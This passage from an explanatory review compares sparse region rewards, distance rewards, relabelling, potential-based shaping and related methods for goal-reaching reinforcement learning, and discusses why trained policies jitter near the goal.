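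They suggest two reasons. First, they measured success by whether the episode ended inside the region, and minimising distance is a different objective. Second, a distance reward penalises early clumsy pushes, so an agent that cannot yet control the box may learn not to touch it, which they observed in some runs.

The experiment replaced the region reward instead of adding to it. This changed the target from a region to a point and the reward from sparse to dense, so the experiment does not show which change made the results worse. It also does not show how relabelling combines with a distance reward that works on its own. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, suggested testing this on a task where shaping alone is known to succeed.

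A year later, Plappert and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards, each with and without relabelling, again using DDPG and five runs each. Every combination solved the simplest task, moving the gripper to a point. On the other arm tasks, relabelling with the sparse reward did best. Agents also learned with relabelling and the dense reward, unlike in 2017, though the tasks and training set-up had changed. Without relabelling, the dense reward was usually easier to learn from. On the robot hand, relabelling worked significantly better with sparse rewards than with dense ones, and DDPG without relabelling often learned nothing.

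Which reward worked better depended on the training method. Plappert and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of sparse rewards under relabelling. First, with a sparse reward, the network that estimates returns only has to distinguish success from failure, while with a dense reward it must also model distances and differences in rotation. Second, a dense reward favours moving directly towards the goal, when it may be better to get a proper grip on the object first. The experiments did not test these explanations separately. The results are also early, come from a single algorithm, and give little evidence about dense rewards that add to the region reward.

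### Sibling Rivalry

Trott and colleagues designed a method, Sibling Rivalry, to get an agent out of local optima while still using distance. The agent runs two episodes with the same policy, start and goal. Each episode then treats the other's final position as an anti-goal, a place to avoid. If an episode ends at s, with goal g and anti-goal h, its reward is

- 1 if d(s, g) ≤ ε
- min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, h)) otherwise.

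Suppose both episodes in a pair finish at the wall, 10 cm apart. Each earns about −1 + 0.1 = −0.9. In another pair, one episode finishes at the wall and the other drifts to the end of the wall. The drifting episode earns −2.6 + 2.4 = −0.2, which is more than an episode earns by finishing at the wall with its sibling nearby. Under the plain distance reward, the drifting episode would earn −2.6, less than the −1 for finishing at the wall.

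However, the episode that stayed at the wall in the second pair earns the most, since min(0, −1 + 2.4) = 0. Learning from it would pull the policy back to the wall. Sibling Rivalry therefore leaves the episode that ended closer to the goal out of the update, unless it reached the goal or the two episodes ended within a chosen distance of each other. The cap at 0 keeps the reward for every failure below the reward of 1 for success. As the agent becomes reliable, almost every episode earns 1, and the reward approaches the original sparse one.

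Trott and colleagues tested the method in two mazes, one for a simulated point and one for a four-legged robot. They ran each method five times.

| Method | Reached the goal in the point maze | Reached the goal in the robot maze |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, distance outside the region | 0 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| PPO, Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| PPO, sparse reward and curiosity bonus | Rarely | 2 of 5 runs |
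| DDPG, sparse reward and relabelling | 1 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs, with low success rates |

PPO is a common algorithm that learns only from fresh episodes of the current policy. The first two rows use the same algorithm and distance measure, and both give a reward of 1 for reaching the region, so the difference comes from the anti-goal and the rule for leaving episodes out. The comparison with relabelling is harder to interpret because the algorithm also changes. Relabelling was at a particular disadvantage here because the goals lay in a distant part of the maze, and what the agent learned about the places it reached did not carry over to them. On the pixel grid, both relabelling and Sibling Rivalry learned quickly.

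The method needs complete episodes and enough control over the environment to give both episodes the same goal, and usually the same start. Its threshold for including the closer episode can also need tuning. Trott and colleagues found that every threshold they tried worked in a long straight corridor, but success depended strongly on the threshold in a long U-shaped maze, where almost every point on the route is farther from the goal than the local optimum is.

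### Adding distance without changing the best policy

Designers can also keep the region reward and add a distance term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, developed the general method, potential-based shaping. The designer picks a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. With Φ = −d, this becomes F = d(s) − γd(s′). Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

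(d₀ − γd₁) + γ(d₁ − γd₂) + γ²(d₂ − γd₃) + … = d₀ − γᵀd_T.

Every distance except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the episode never ends and distances are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero, which leaves d₀. Every policy that starts from the same state therefore gains the same amount, so their ranking does not change. By the same sum, from any later state s, the best achievable return after each action rises by the same d(s), so the best action does not change either.

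Standing still earns no more from the shaping term in the long run than driving to the goal, and it delays the region reward. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still 10 m from the goal earns 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1 at every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 over an endless episode. A robot that drives straight to the goal at 1 m per step collects the same discounted total in ten steps.

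The guarantee can fail in episodes of fixed length. After 50 steps at γ = 0.99, the leftover term is −0.605 times the final distance, which penalizes ending far from the goal and can change the best policy. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode removes this term. The idle robot then receives 10 on the last step, which brings its total to d₀, the same as every other robot's.

Leaving out γ also breaks the guarantee. The reward d(s) − d(s′) looks more natural, since standing still earns nothing, but its discounted sum over an endless episode is

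d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

This is again a distance reward, scaled down by 1 − γ. The rewards with λ = 0 and λ = 1 that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested therefore rank policies identically if they use the same exponent and episode length is unlimited. Neither tests potential-based shaping, which adds its term to the region reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, potential differences are the only rewards that can be added without risking a change in the best policy.

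### Why a safe reward can still be slow

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent finds it quickly. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that for algorithms that keep a table of Q-values, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential Φ(s) to the initial values. Given the same experience, a learner with shaping and a learner with those initial values make identical updates, and under the usual rules for picking actions they behave identically. Shaping with the negative distance to the goal, −d, is therefore equivalent to starting with a guess that places closer to the goal are better. Where a wall blocks the direct path, the guess is wrong, and the agent has to correct it through experience.

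How long an agent takes to first reach the goal depends on whether its initial value estimates are too high or too low. Wiewiora notes that if they are too low, this time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, it grows only polynomially. When the estimates are too high, trying an action lowers its estimated value, so the agent moves on to other actions.

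Suppose a wall blocks the idle robot's way 10 m from the goal, all its initial Q-values are zero, and the region reward is the 0/1 version. Waiting earns 0.1 per step from shaping, so it soon looks better than every untried action, and the robot leaves only if it happens to act at random. With the −1/0 version, waiting earns −0.9 per step, so the untried actions look better. Two region rewards can therefore lead to very different exploration even if they rank policies identically.

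### Learned temporal distances

Temporal distance counts the steps to the goal, so going around an obstacle counts as progress. If the robot at the wall moves 10 cm per step, its temporal distance falls from 50 steps to 26 by the time it reaches the wall's end. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) defines temporal distance as the base-γ logarithm of the best achievable value when the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal. In a deterministic environment, this equals the length of the shortest path in steps.

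The agent has to learn this distance from experience, and a robot that has never gone around the wall has no data showing that the route exists. Much recent work avoids this problem by training on a fixed, previously collected dataset. Park and colleagues describe each goal by its temporal distances from all other states, and their learned version of this description improved results across 20 such tasks. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multistep Quasimetric Distances*, use learned temporal distances to reach distant goals.

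More accurate distances do not always produce better policies. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, replaced learned goal descriptions with exact ones computed from the maze layout. The exact version did better in two of nine comparisons and worse in one, with no clear difference in the other six. Giving the agent a richer description of its own position helped far more, raising success in one large maze from 32% to 84%. These experiments used a fixed dataset and treated temporal distance as an input rather than a reward, so they do not show whether exact distances would help an agent explore.

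### Dense rewards and the triangle inequality

Temporal distances obey the triangle inequality, so the fastest route from x to z never takes longer than going from x to y and then from y to z. They need not be symmetric, since climbing a hill may take longer than descending it. Such a distance is called a quasimetric if it is zero from a state to itself and positive between different states. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) shows that optimal goal-reaching values, with the sign reversed, are always quasimetrics, although the values of an imperfect policy may not be.

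Designers can use the triangle inequality to speed up learning. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a network that can only represent values satisfying the inequality, which leaves fewer possibilities to search. *NFTR* (2026) uses the inequality to measure detours without requiring the learned distances to be accurate.

The returns from a plain distance reward can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose an agent walks 10 steps along a line to its goal and, after each step, receives a penalty equal to its remaining distance. The penalties for the whole walk total 9 + 8 + … + 0 = 45. If the midpoint is the goal of the first half, the penalties for each half total 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10. The total for the direct journey is more than twice the combined total for the two halves, so a network that enforces the inequality cannot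 represent these totals.

Valieva and Banerjee (2025), in *Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, asked when potential-based shaping preserves the inequality. Their potential is

Φ = −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

where n is the distance divided by the length of one step. This is the return under the −1/0 reward if the agent needed exactly n steps. Unlike −d, it can never be too pessimistic as long as n is at most the true number of steps. It also removes the reward for idleness. Standing still earns 1 − γⁿ from shaping and −1 from the region reward, a net loss of γⁿ at any distance.

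Valieva and Banerjee state that the shaped values keep the triangle inequality if the potential is never below the true optimal value. They show with a three-state example that a potential can preserve the optimal policy and still break the inequality.

Their condition is not enough either, as the wall shows. Straight-line distance satisfies it, since no route is shorter than the straight line. Without discounting, the shaped cost of a journey is its true number of steps minus the straight-line number:

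| Journey | True steps | Straight-line steps | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot to end of wall | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| End of wall to goal | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| Robot to goal | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The inequality would require 40 ≤ 0 + 0. Discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces the 40 to about 30 and leaves the zeros unchanged. The proof in *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (Valieva and Banerjee, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, adds the shaping terms of both parts of the journey as if they all referred to the final goal, but the terms in the first part refer to the intermediate goal. The condition does ensure that shaped values never exceed zero, which the network also requires.

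The experiments are more encouraging. In the 2024 version, Valieva and Banerjee added shaping to the −1/0 reward in 12 of the arm and hand tasks from Plappert and colleagues, with relabelling and a network that enforces the inequality. Over five runs, shaping significantly improved learning in four tasks and did not significantly worsen it in any. Shaping alone may not explain the whole gain, because the shaped agents also had a tighter limit on their value estimates, and Valieva and Banerjee chose the step length that gave the best performance. They claimed in the 2024 version that dense rewards meeting the condition can never slow learning, but present this as a conjecture in the 2025 version.

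Still, these results show that dense rewards and relabelling can work together. The main difference from the 2017 experiments is that shaping supplemented the region reward instead of replacing it.

### Using distance to choose what to practise

*DISCOVER* leaves the reward sparse and uses estimated distances to decide which goals the agent should practise. Before each episode, it scores every goal that the agent has already reached:

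score(g) = α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*)]

Here s₀ is the start and g* is the final target. V is the average of several value networks' estimates, and σ measures how much those estimates differ. The first bracket favours goals that the agent can probably reach but has not yet mastered. The second favours goals that seem close to the target or whose distance from it is still uncertain. The method adjusts α so that the agent reaches about half of its practice goals. After reaching a practice goal, the agent acts at random for the rest of the episode, and relabelling turns the experience into training data.

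When the robot is at a wall, its position may at first score well as a practice goal because it seems close to the target. Once the networks all predict that the target is many steps away from there, other practice goals score higher, so the robot can leave the dead end without needing a reward for moving away.

In tests with ten runs per method, DISCOVER learned hard maze and robot-arm tasks faster than other ways of choosing goals. Its advantage was clearest in mazes with more than two dimensions. It solved mazes with up to six dimensions, while methods that explored in all directions failed above three. The likely reason, based on a theoretical analysis under simplifying assumptions, is that the number of episodes DISCOVER needs grows with the number of steps to the target and not with the size of the whole space.

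DISCOVER can also use straight-line distance in place of V(g, g*). In a hard maze, this made exploration only marginally faster than learning the values from scratch. A misleading distance is less dangerous here than in a reward, because it can waste practice on the wrong goals but cannot make standing at the wall the best policy. DISCOVER also needs extra computation for several value networks, and it still depends on their estimates generalizing to places the agent has not reached.

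### Which method suits which task

A region reward may be enough on its own if an untrained agent sometimes enters the success region, and starting with a wide tolerance can make these early successes more common. If successes are too rare, relabelling is a good first choice when failed attempts leave the box in many different places, but not when the box never moves.

When the path to the goal is mostly clear, potential-based shaping is an easy addition to the region reward. The −1/0 version of that reward is preferable, with a potential that does not overestimate the number of steps to the goal. Replacing the region reward with a plain distance reward is riskier, even on a clear path, if the agent must first learn to handle an object.

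When obstacles make straight-line distance misleading, the choice of method depends on how the agent is trained. Sibling Rivalry suits algorithms that learn from fresh episodes in a simulator that can repeat the same start and goal. DISCOVER suits off-policy training towards a distant target, especially when the space is too large to explore in every direction. Learned temporal distances are most promising when existing data includes routes around the obstacles.

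## Which reward gives the better final policy?

The reward that makes an agent learn faster can still give a worse final policy. Published comparisons of final policies differ on which reward is best. A sparse minimum-time reward produced the best policies on a simulated two-jointed arm. A distance reward produced the best policies in a simulated chemical reactor, and also did better on average across four simulated control tasks. These differences depended more on how often the agent could succeed by chance, when episodes ended and how much precision the task required than on whether the reward used a region or a point.

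### Three rewards for one arm

Vasan and colleagues trained agents on an easy and a hard version of the two-jointed reaching task, which differ in target size. They compared the three rewards described earlier. The guiding reward is 1 inside the target and minus the distance outside it. The contact reward is 1 inside and 0 outside. The minimum-time reward is −1 per step until the fingertip reaches the target and has almost stopped. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that maximises the return plus a bonus for varied actions. They kept the same settings for every reward and ran each version 30 times.

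Under the minimum-time reward, the episode continues after a timeout. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it is, and the agent is also penalized for the time the reset takes. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of −385. The time limit therefore doesn't cap the penalty for failure, whereas it did for the risky route above.

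Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, a little more slowly with the contact reward, and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also gave the most variation between runs. But over 500 test episodes of 5,000 steps each, the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times faster on the easy task and twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer, which earned them more than 500 extra reward.

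Vasan and colleagues then scored the policies on each other's rewards. On the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies scored about as well as the guiding policies on the easy task and better on the hard one. On the contact reward, the contact policies matched or slightly beat the guiding policies, but the minimum-time policies beat both. On the minimum-time reward, the guiding and contact policies scored poorly because they struggled to bring the fingertip almost to a stop.

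The guiding agents on the hard task had not found the best policy for their own reward, since policies trained on a different reward scored higher on it. The same is true of the contact agents on both tasks. These agents therefore arrived more slowly because they failed to learn the best policy, not because the rewards favour different behaviour, as they do for policies A and B. More training might have narrowed the gap.

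### What made the minimum-time policies better

All three rewards define the goal as a region rather than a point, so this feature cannot explain the advantage of the minimum-time reward. The guiding reward is constant inside the target, so its agent gains nothing by moving from the edge to the centre. Replacing the guiding reward's distance term with the contact reward's constant 0 slowed learning but did not make the final policies worse.

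Switching from contact to minimum-time rewards changed how episodes end, but in theory this should matter little. With the discount factor of 0.99, an episode of 1,000 steps is practically endless, so both rewards rank policies by the expected value of γ^τ if the agent can stay in the target. The main difference is that the minimum-time agent has to brake before timing stops.

Ending the episode on arrival changes the data the agent learns from. SAC's replay buffer held 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. If an agent reaches the target in 50 steps, fixed-length episodes fill 95% of the buffer with steps spent sitting in the target. If episodes end on arrival, the same buffer holds about 2,000 reaches from different starting positions. This difference in data is a plausible reason for the faster arrival, but the experiment did not test it.

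The braking condition probably explains why the minimum-time policies stayed in the target longer, although they received no reward for staying. An agent that arrives almost at rest is less likely to drift out again. Without such a condition, an agent that reaches the target may not stay there. *PolicyIK* (2026) describes a controller that brings a robot arm within 1 mm and 0.2° of a target pose. One part of its reward is given for reducing the error but not for staying within the tolerance. Without an additional reward for every step within the tolerance, the trained policies more often reached it and then left.

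Separating these effects would require testing at least one more version of the task, such as a minimum-time reward without the braking condition or a contact reward with it. The current result favours the combination of a −1 reward per step, episodes that end on arrival, a low-speed requirement and resets after a time limit.

### How often an untrained agent hits the goal

The minimum-time reward gives an agent nothing to learn from until it first reaches the goal. Vasan and colleagues therefore measured the goal-hit rate, the number of times an untrained policy reaches the goal in 20,000 steps. This policy samples its actions from a normal distribution.

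The hit rate depends on the time limit. A long limit gives the agent more time to reach the goal by chance, but it also leaves the agent stuck for longer in unhelpful positions. With a limit of 75 steps, 20,000 steps contain at least 266 attempts, but with a limit of 750 they may contain only 27. Vasan and colleagues tried several limits on the reaching tasks and on Ball-in-Cup, where the agent must swing a ball into a cup. Limits with more hits also led to better learning. They conclude that designers should treat the time limit as a setting to tune and not as part of the task. Under the minimum-time reward, changing the limit doesn't change the task because only reaching the goal ends an episode.

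Their rule of thumb is that 10 hits in 20,000 steps are enough. At that rate, a full replay buffer contains about 50 hits. SAC learns from random batches of 256 steps, so about one batch in eight includes a hit. The threshold therefore depends on buffer and batch size, and other set-ups may need a different one.

They then used the rule to set up four tasks on physical robots, which learned from camera images with a reward of −1 per step.

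| Robot | The episode ends when | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | a bean bag fills over 12% of the image | 3, 6 or 30 s | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm | a red target fills over 1.5% of the image | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create, a wheeled robot | a green note fills at least 20% of the image | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot | its charger's symbol is centred and fills about 25% of the image | 30 s | 11 | 160,000 |

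SAC learned all four tasks from scratch, with five runs each. The Vector robot, which acts only ten times a second, needed about 4.4 hours of experience, and the UR5 needed about 1.1 hours. These results support using the rule to predict that learning will succeed. They are weaker evidence about what happens below the threshold, because Vasan and colleagues chose the time limits to stay above it.

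The real-robot experiments compared the minimum-time reward with a guiding reward only on the two arms. The minimum-time policies stayed on target longer but were only marginally faster, whereas in simulation they had a large speed advantage. The guiding reward also differed from the one used in simulation. It was a score from 0 to 4 that rose as red pixels filled more of the image and moved towards its centre, with no separate bonus for success.

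### Two comparisons that favour distance

*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) compared three rewards for a simulated chemical reactor in which the agent must bring a concentration to a target value and hold it there. The rewards were minus the absolute error, minus the squared error, and a region reward of 1 when the squared error was below 0.003 (an absolute error below about 0.055).

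The agent trained with the absolute-error reward tracked the set-point well. The agent trained with the squared-error reward learned more slowly once it was close to the set-point. This fits the shape of the reward, because at an error of 0.05 the squared error changes only a tenth as fast as the absolute error. The agent trained with the region reward had trouble early on because it rarely earned any reward, and it could not reduce its error below the threshold.

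Longer training or a larger weight on the reward could help the squared-error agent, because its reward is still highest exactly at the set-point. Longer training cannot give the region agent a reason to close its remaining gap, because that gap results from rewarding a region instead of a point.

The experiment is otherwise weak evidence. Bloor and colleagues trained one agent per reward with DDPG at its default settings, for only 15,000 steps. They plot the concentration over time but report no final errors or repeated runs. A single unlucky run could have changed which reward did better. They aimed to show that users of the software can define their own rewards.

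In a larger comparison, *A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning*, Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl (2021) tested minus the distance against the −1/0 region reward on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, reaching with a two-jointed arm, pushing an object and reaching with the seven-jointed Fetch arm. The tolerance was 1 cm for the arm tasks and 0.15 radians, about 9°, for the pendulum. The printed formulas for the arm tasks reverse the inequality, which must be a misprint given the high success rates. They trained four algorithms with five runs each, for 2 million steps on the pendulum and 10 million on the other tasks, and tested the policies on 1,000 episodes per task.

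The success rate averaged 77% with the distance reward and 63% with the region reward, but the gap varied greatly between algorithms. TD3, listed in the table, is a refinement of DDPG.

| Algorithm | Distance reward, mean success | Region reward, mean success | Largest gap on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 95% | 93% | 91% and 88%, Fetch |
| TD3 | 96% | 66% | 98% and 8%, two-jointed arm |
| SAC | 92% | 86% | 95% and 75%, pendulum |
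| PPO | 25% | 8% | 90% and 4%, Fetch |

Two of the 16 combinations of task and algorithm, TD3 on the two-jointed arm and PPO on Fetch, account for most of the average gap between the two rewards. Without them, the gap falls from about 14 percentage points to 3. On the two-jointed arm, DDPG and SAC both succeeded 97% of the time with the region reward, so the task can be learned with that reward.

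Mohtasib and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁷ when they leave out PPO. The test they used cannot produce a value that small from twelve pairs of averages, so they probably compared individual runs. The result is therefore convincing for these tasks and algorithms, but repeated runs of the same combinations give little evidence about other tasks or algorithms.

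Agents trained on the region reward had a lower success rate than agents trained on the distance reward, even though success rate is what the region reward is meant to maximise. Vasan and colleagues found a similar result on their hard task, where agents trained on the guiding reward scored lower on that same reward. In both studies, the lower-scoring agents had failed to optimise their own reward, so neither gap shows that the rewards favour different behaviour.

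Mohtasib and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to changing only the reward's density. They trained an image classifier to estimate the probability that the task was complete. One reward rose smoothly with this probability, and the other was 0 when the probability was at least 50% and −1 otherwise. Average success was 57% with the smooth reward and 50% with the cut-off reward. Again, much of the gap comes from one combination, SAC on the pendulum, which had 99% success with the smooth reward and 38% with the cut-off reward.

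### When success is rare

The closest recent counterpart to the arm experiments is by Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robot arms to reach targets anywhere in their full range of motion, and not just above a table. Episodes lasted 125 steps, or five seconds, and continued after the arm reached the target, though a collision ended them. They compared three rewards:

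- sparse: 1 inside the target and 0 outside
- semi-sparse: the same bonus plus a term that falls linearly with distance
- dense: proportional to exp(−20d), with d in metres and no bonus for success.

With a target radius of 1 cm, the sparse reward failed. A random policy had a 0.006% chance of reaching the target in an episode, so it took about 2 million steps on average to receive its first reward. The other two rewards worked, and the dense one led to faster learning and a more precise final position.

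Weihing and Eivazi present the failure as contrary to the findings of Vasan and colleagues, but the low goal-hit rate explains the difference. One hit in 2 million steps is about a thousandth of the rate that Vasan and colleagues consider sufficient. The reward that failed was also the contact type with fixed-length episodes, not the minimum-time reward that had done best. The experiment shows that a region reward on its own can be useless when success is rare enough, but not that a trained minimum-time policy would be worse.

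Weihing and Eivazi's dense reward is a distance reward concentrated near the target. It falls to 82% of its maximum at 1 cm, 37% at 5 cm and 2% at 20 cm. Switching from the semi-sparse reward to the dense one both removed the success bonus and changed the shape of the distance term, so either change could explain the better precision. When they added an obstacle and a penalty for getting close to it, the semi-sparse agent did slightly better than the dense one. It learned a little more slowly but collided with itself 1.5% less and with the obstacle 1% less.

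If agents can find the goal under either reward, reward density may affect only how fast they learn. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version of the reward depended on the direction and size of each turn, while the other gave −1 per step. Both gave 100 for reaching the target. Over five runs, the agent with −1 per step learned more slowly but reached the same final performance.

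*WoVR* (2026) found the same pattern with learned rewards for robot policies that take images and instructions as input. It changed only the reward model, comparing one that estimated success with one that estimated gradual progress. Neither measured physical distance. The progress reward sped up early learning, but final performance was similar. Generating experience with the progress model also took about three times as long, so learning in fewer training steps did not necessarily save computing time.

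### When success takes more than being close

Many tasks have a success condition that distance does not capture, such as staying put, pressing a button or gripping an object. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025) trained over 500 policies for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, varying the weights of a distance penalty, a success bonus and an effort penalty. In the pointing task, the arm must keep its fingertip inside a sphere for half a second.

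Without the effort penalty, agents trained with only the distance penalty often hovered near the edge of the sphere and did not stay inside long enough. Agents trained with only the bonus learned to point at targets near the arm's starting position and missed the rest. Each group succeeded less than 25% of the time, while agents trained with both terms succeeded at least 90% of the time. The hovering may depend on how distance is measured. Selder and colleagues measure it to a point in some tasks and to a surface in others. If it is measured to the sphere's surface here, an agent with its fingertip at the edge already gets almost no penalty.

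Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Model Breathe?* that agents needed both a distance term and a bonus to press a button of a given colour. Without the bonus they consistently failed, and without the distance term they never succeeded more than 25% of the time.

The result was different when the fingertip had to follow a moving sphere for ten seconds. Agents trained with only the bonus followed the sphere accurately, while those trained with only the distance penalty stayed close but trembled, and those trained with both sometimes slipped outside. The bonus probably worked better here because the agent now earned it at every moment inside the sphere instead of only after half a second, which made early successes easier to find. However, Selder and colleagues trained the bonus-only agents just once per setting and most others three times, so this advantage needs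 to be replicated.

Distance rewards can also fall short when a robot has to grip an object. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a distance reward with one based on how much of the camera image the target fills. Both included a bonus for arrival, and they led to similar final performance at reaching. At picking objects up, only 2 of 11 runs succeeded more than 90% of the time with the object's position as the goal and a distance reward, compared with 9 of 11 with the image-based goal and reward. In the failed distance-reward runs, the gripper hovered near the object. The image-based reward counted the target only when it appeared between the gripper's fingers, which encouraged the alignment needed for a grip. Because the comparison changed the description of the goal as well as the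 reward, the reward may not explain all of the difference.

### What the differences are due to

The table lists what changed in the comparisons that bear most directly on the final policy.

| Comparison | What changed | Better final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Vasan and colleagues, guiding and contact | Dense or constant reward outside the region | Contact, slightly, or neither |
| Vasan and colleagues, contact and minimum-time | Ending on arrival, braking condition, time limit | Minimum-time |
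| Bloor and colleagues, absolute error and region | Point or region, dense or sparse | Absolute error |
| Mohtasib and colleagues, distance and region | Point or region, dense or sparse | Distance, mostly through two combinations |
| Weihing and Eivazi, sparse and semi-sparse | Distance term added to the region bonus | Semi-sparse |
| *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* | Dense reward or −1 per step before arrival | Neither |

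The clearest effect of rewarding a region instead of a point is the limit on precision in the reactor. A better algorithm would not remove this limit, because it follows from the definition of the reward. None of these comparisons changes the target from a point to a region while keeping the reward dense. Lawrence and Mesbah's pendulum experiment doesn't either, because its bell-shaped reward also peaks at a point. Comparing −d with −max(0, d − ε) would change the target this way and keep the reward dense, at least outside the tolerance.

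When sparse rewards fail, it is mostly because the agent doesn't find the goal or doesn't learn from its few successes. These failures depend on the size of the target, the time limit and the algorithm. On one task, the same success-region reward led to 97% success with DDPG and 8% with TD3, a larger difference than most of those between rewards.

Ending the episode on arrival, together with the braking condition and resets, best explains the large gains in the simulated reaching tasks. Those gains are little evidence for a region reward with fixed-length episodes, which did no better than the guiding reward or only slightly better. The comparisons also do not show what effect the timing of the distance penalty has. Some work on legged robots changes that timing by rewarding only the final position.

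## Why do policies jitter near the goal?

An agent that has reached its goal still has to choose an action at every step. Many trained policies jitter at this point, changing their actions rapidly for no useful purpose. Others settle a short distance from the goal, and this distance is called the steady-state error. The shape of the reward near the goal affects both problems, but much of the jitter comes from how agents learn.

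### The slope at the goal

If d is the distance to the goal, the slope of −d stays the same all the way to the goal, while the slope of −d² shrinks to zero there. A success-region reward is constant inside the region and jumps at the edge.

How far an agent should move depends on this slope and on the penalty for control effort. Suppose a gripper slides along a line, x is its position in metres from the goal, and an action u moves it to x′ = x + u. The gripper starts at x = 0.03, inside a success region with ε = 0.05. Control effort is either |u| or u², weighted by 0.1. The table gives the action that minimises the total penalty for a single step.

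| Penalty | Best action | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance + 0.1 × squared effort | −0.0273 | 0.0027 |
| Absolute distance + 0.1 × absolute effort | −0.03 | 0 |
| 1 if outside the region + 0.1 × either effort | 0 | 0.03 |
| Distance beyond the tolerance + 0.1 × either effort | 0 | 0.03 |

With squares, the penalty is (x + u)² + 0.1u². It is lowest where 2(x + u) + 0.2u = 0, which gives u = −x/1.1. The gripper therefore stops with 1/11 of the distance left, because moving any closer would add more to the effort penalty than it would take off the distance penalty. With absolute values, each millimetre of movement towards the goal reduces the distance penalty by 1 and adds 0.1 for effort, so the gripper goes all the way. If the effort weight were above 1, it would not move at all. Under the region penalty, the gripper is already inside the region, so moving would only add an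 effort penalty. The last row gives the same answer with a reward that is dense outside the region. This shows that the gripper stays still because the reward is flat inside the region, not because it is sparse.

The form of the effort penalty matters too. With squared distance and absolute effort, the best action for one step is also 0, because at 3 cm from the goal the squared distance falls by only 0.06 per metre moved, while the effort penalty rises by 0.1. But if the gripper will stay near the goal for many steps, moving becomes worthwhile, because it incurs the effort penalty once and reduces the distance penalty at every later step. Under the region penalty, staying still remains best however long the episode lasts.

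### Disturbances and sensor noise

Now suppose a random push with standard deviation σ = 0.005 shifts the gripper at every step. An agent following the quadratic rule u = −x/1.1 responds to every push. An agent with a tolerance can wait until the gripper leaves the region, then move it back to the centre or only as far as the edge.

| Rule | Average movement per step | Average squared movement per step | Typical distance from the goal | Steps outside the region |
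|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.0036 | 0.83σ² | 0.005 | Practically none |
| Return to the centre | 0.0005 | σ² | 0.02 | About 1 in 100 |
| Return to the edge | 0.0002 | 0.06σ² | 0.03 | About 1 in 15 |

Returning to the centre cuts total movement to about an eighth but increases squared effort by a fifth. Random pushes partly cancel out, so an uncorrected gripper takes about (ε/σ)² = 100 steps to drift 5 cm. Its expected squared drift grows by σ² per step, so correcting 100 steps of drift in one movement takes a squared effort of about 100σ². Whether a tolerance saves effort therefore depends on whether effort is measured by total movement or by squared effort. Returning only to the edge saves effort on both measures, but the next push often moves the gripper back outside.

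Pushes make some correction necessary, because an uncorrected gripper eventually drifts away, but sensor noise alone does not. Suppose the gripper starts exactly on the goal and nothing pushes it, but each position reading has a random error with the same standard deviation of 0.005. The quadratic rule then moves the gripper by 0.0049 per step on average and typically keeps it 0.0046 from the goal. Both tolerance rules leave the gripper where it is, because a reading would have to be wrong by ten standard deviations to trigger them.

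*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two causes in general. The action changes over time because the state changes and because the noise changes, and the policy's sensitivity to its input multiplies both changes. In the example, the quadratic rule has a sensitivity of 10/11 everywhere, while the tolerance rules have zero sensitivity inside the region.

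### Dead bands and zone control

Engineers have long used a tolerance to avoid needless corrections. A thermostat set to 20°C may switch the heating on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C, and do nothing in between. Engineers call this range a dead band. Without one, the heating would switch on and off at every small fluctuation.

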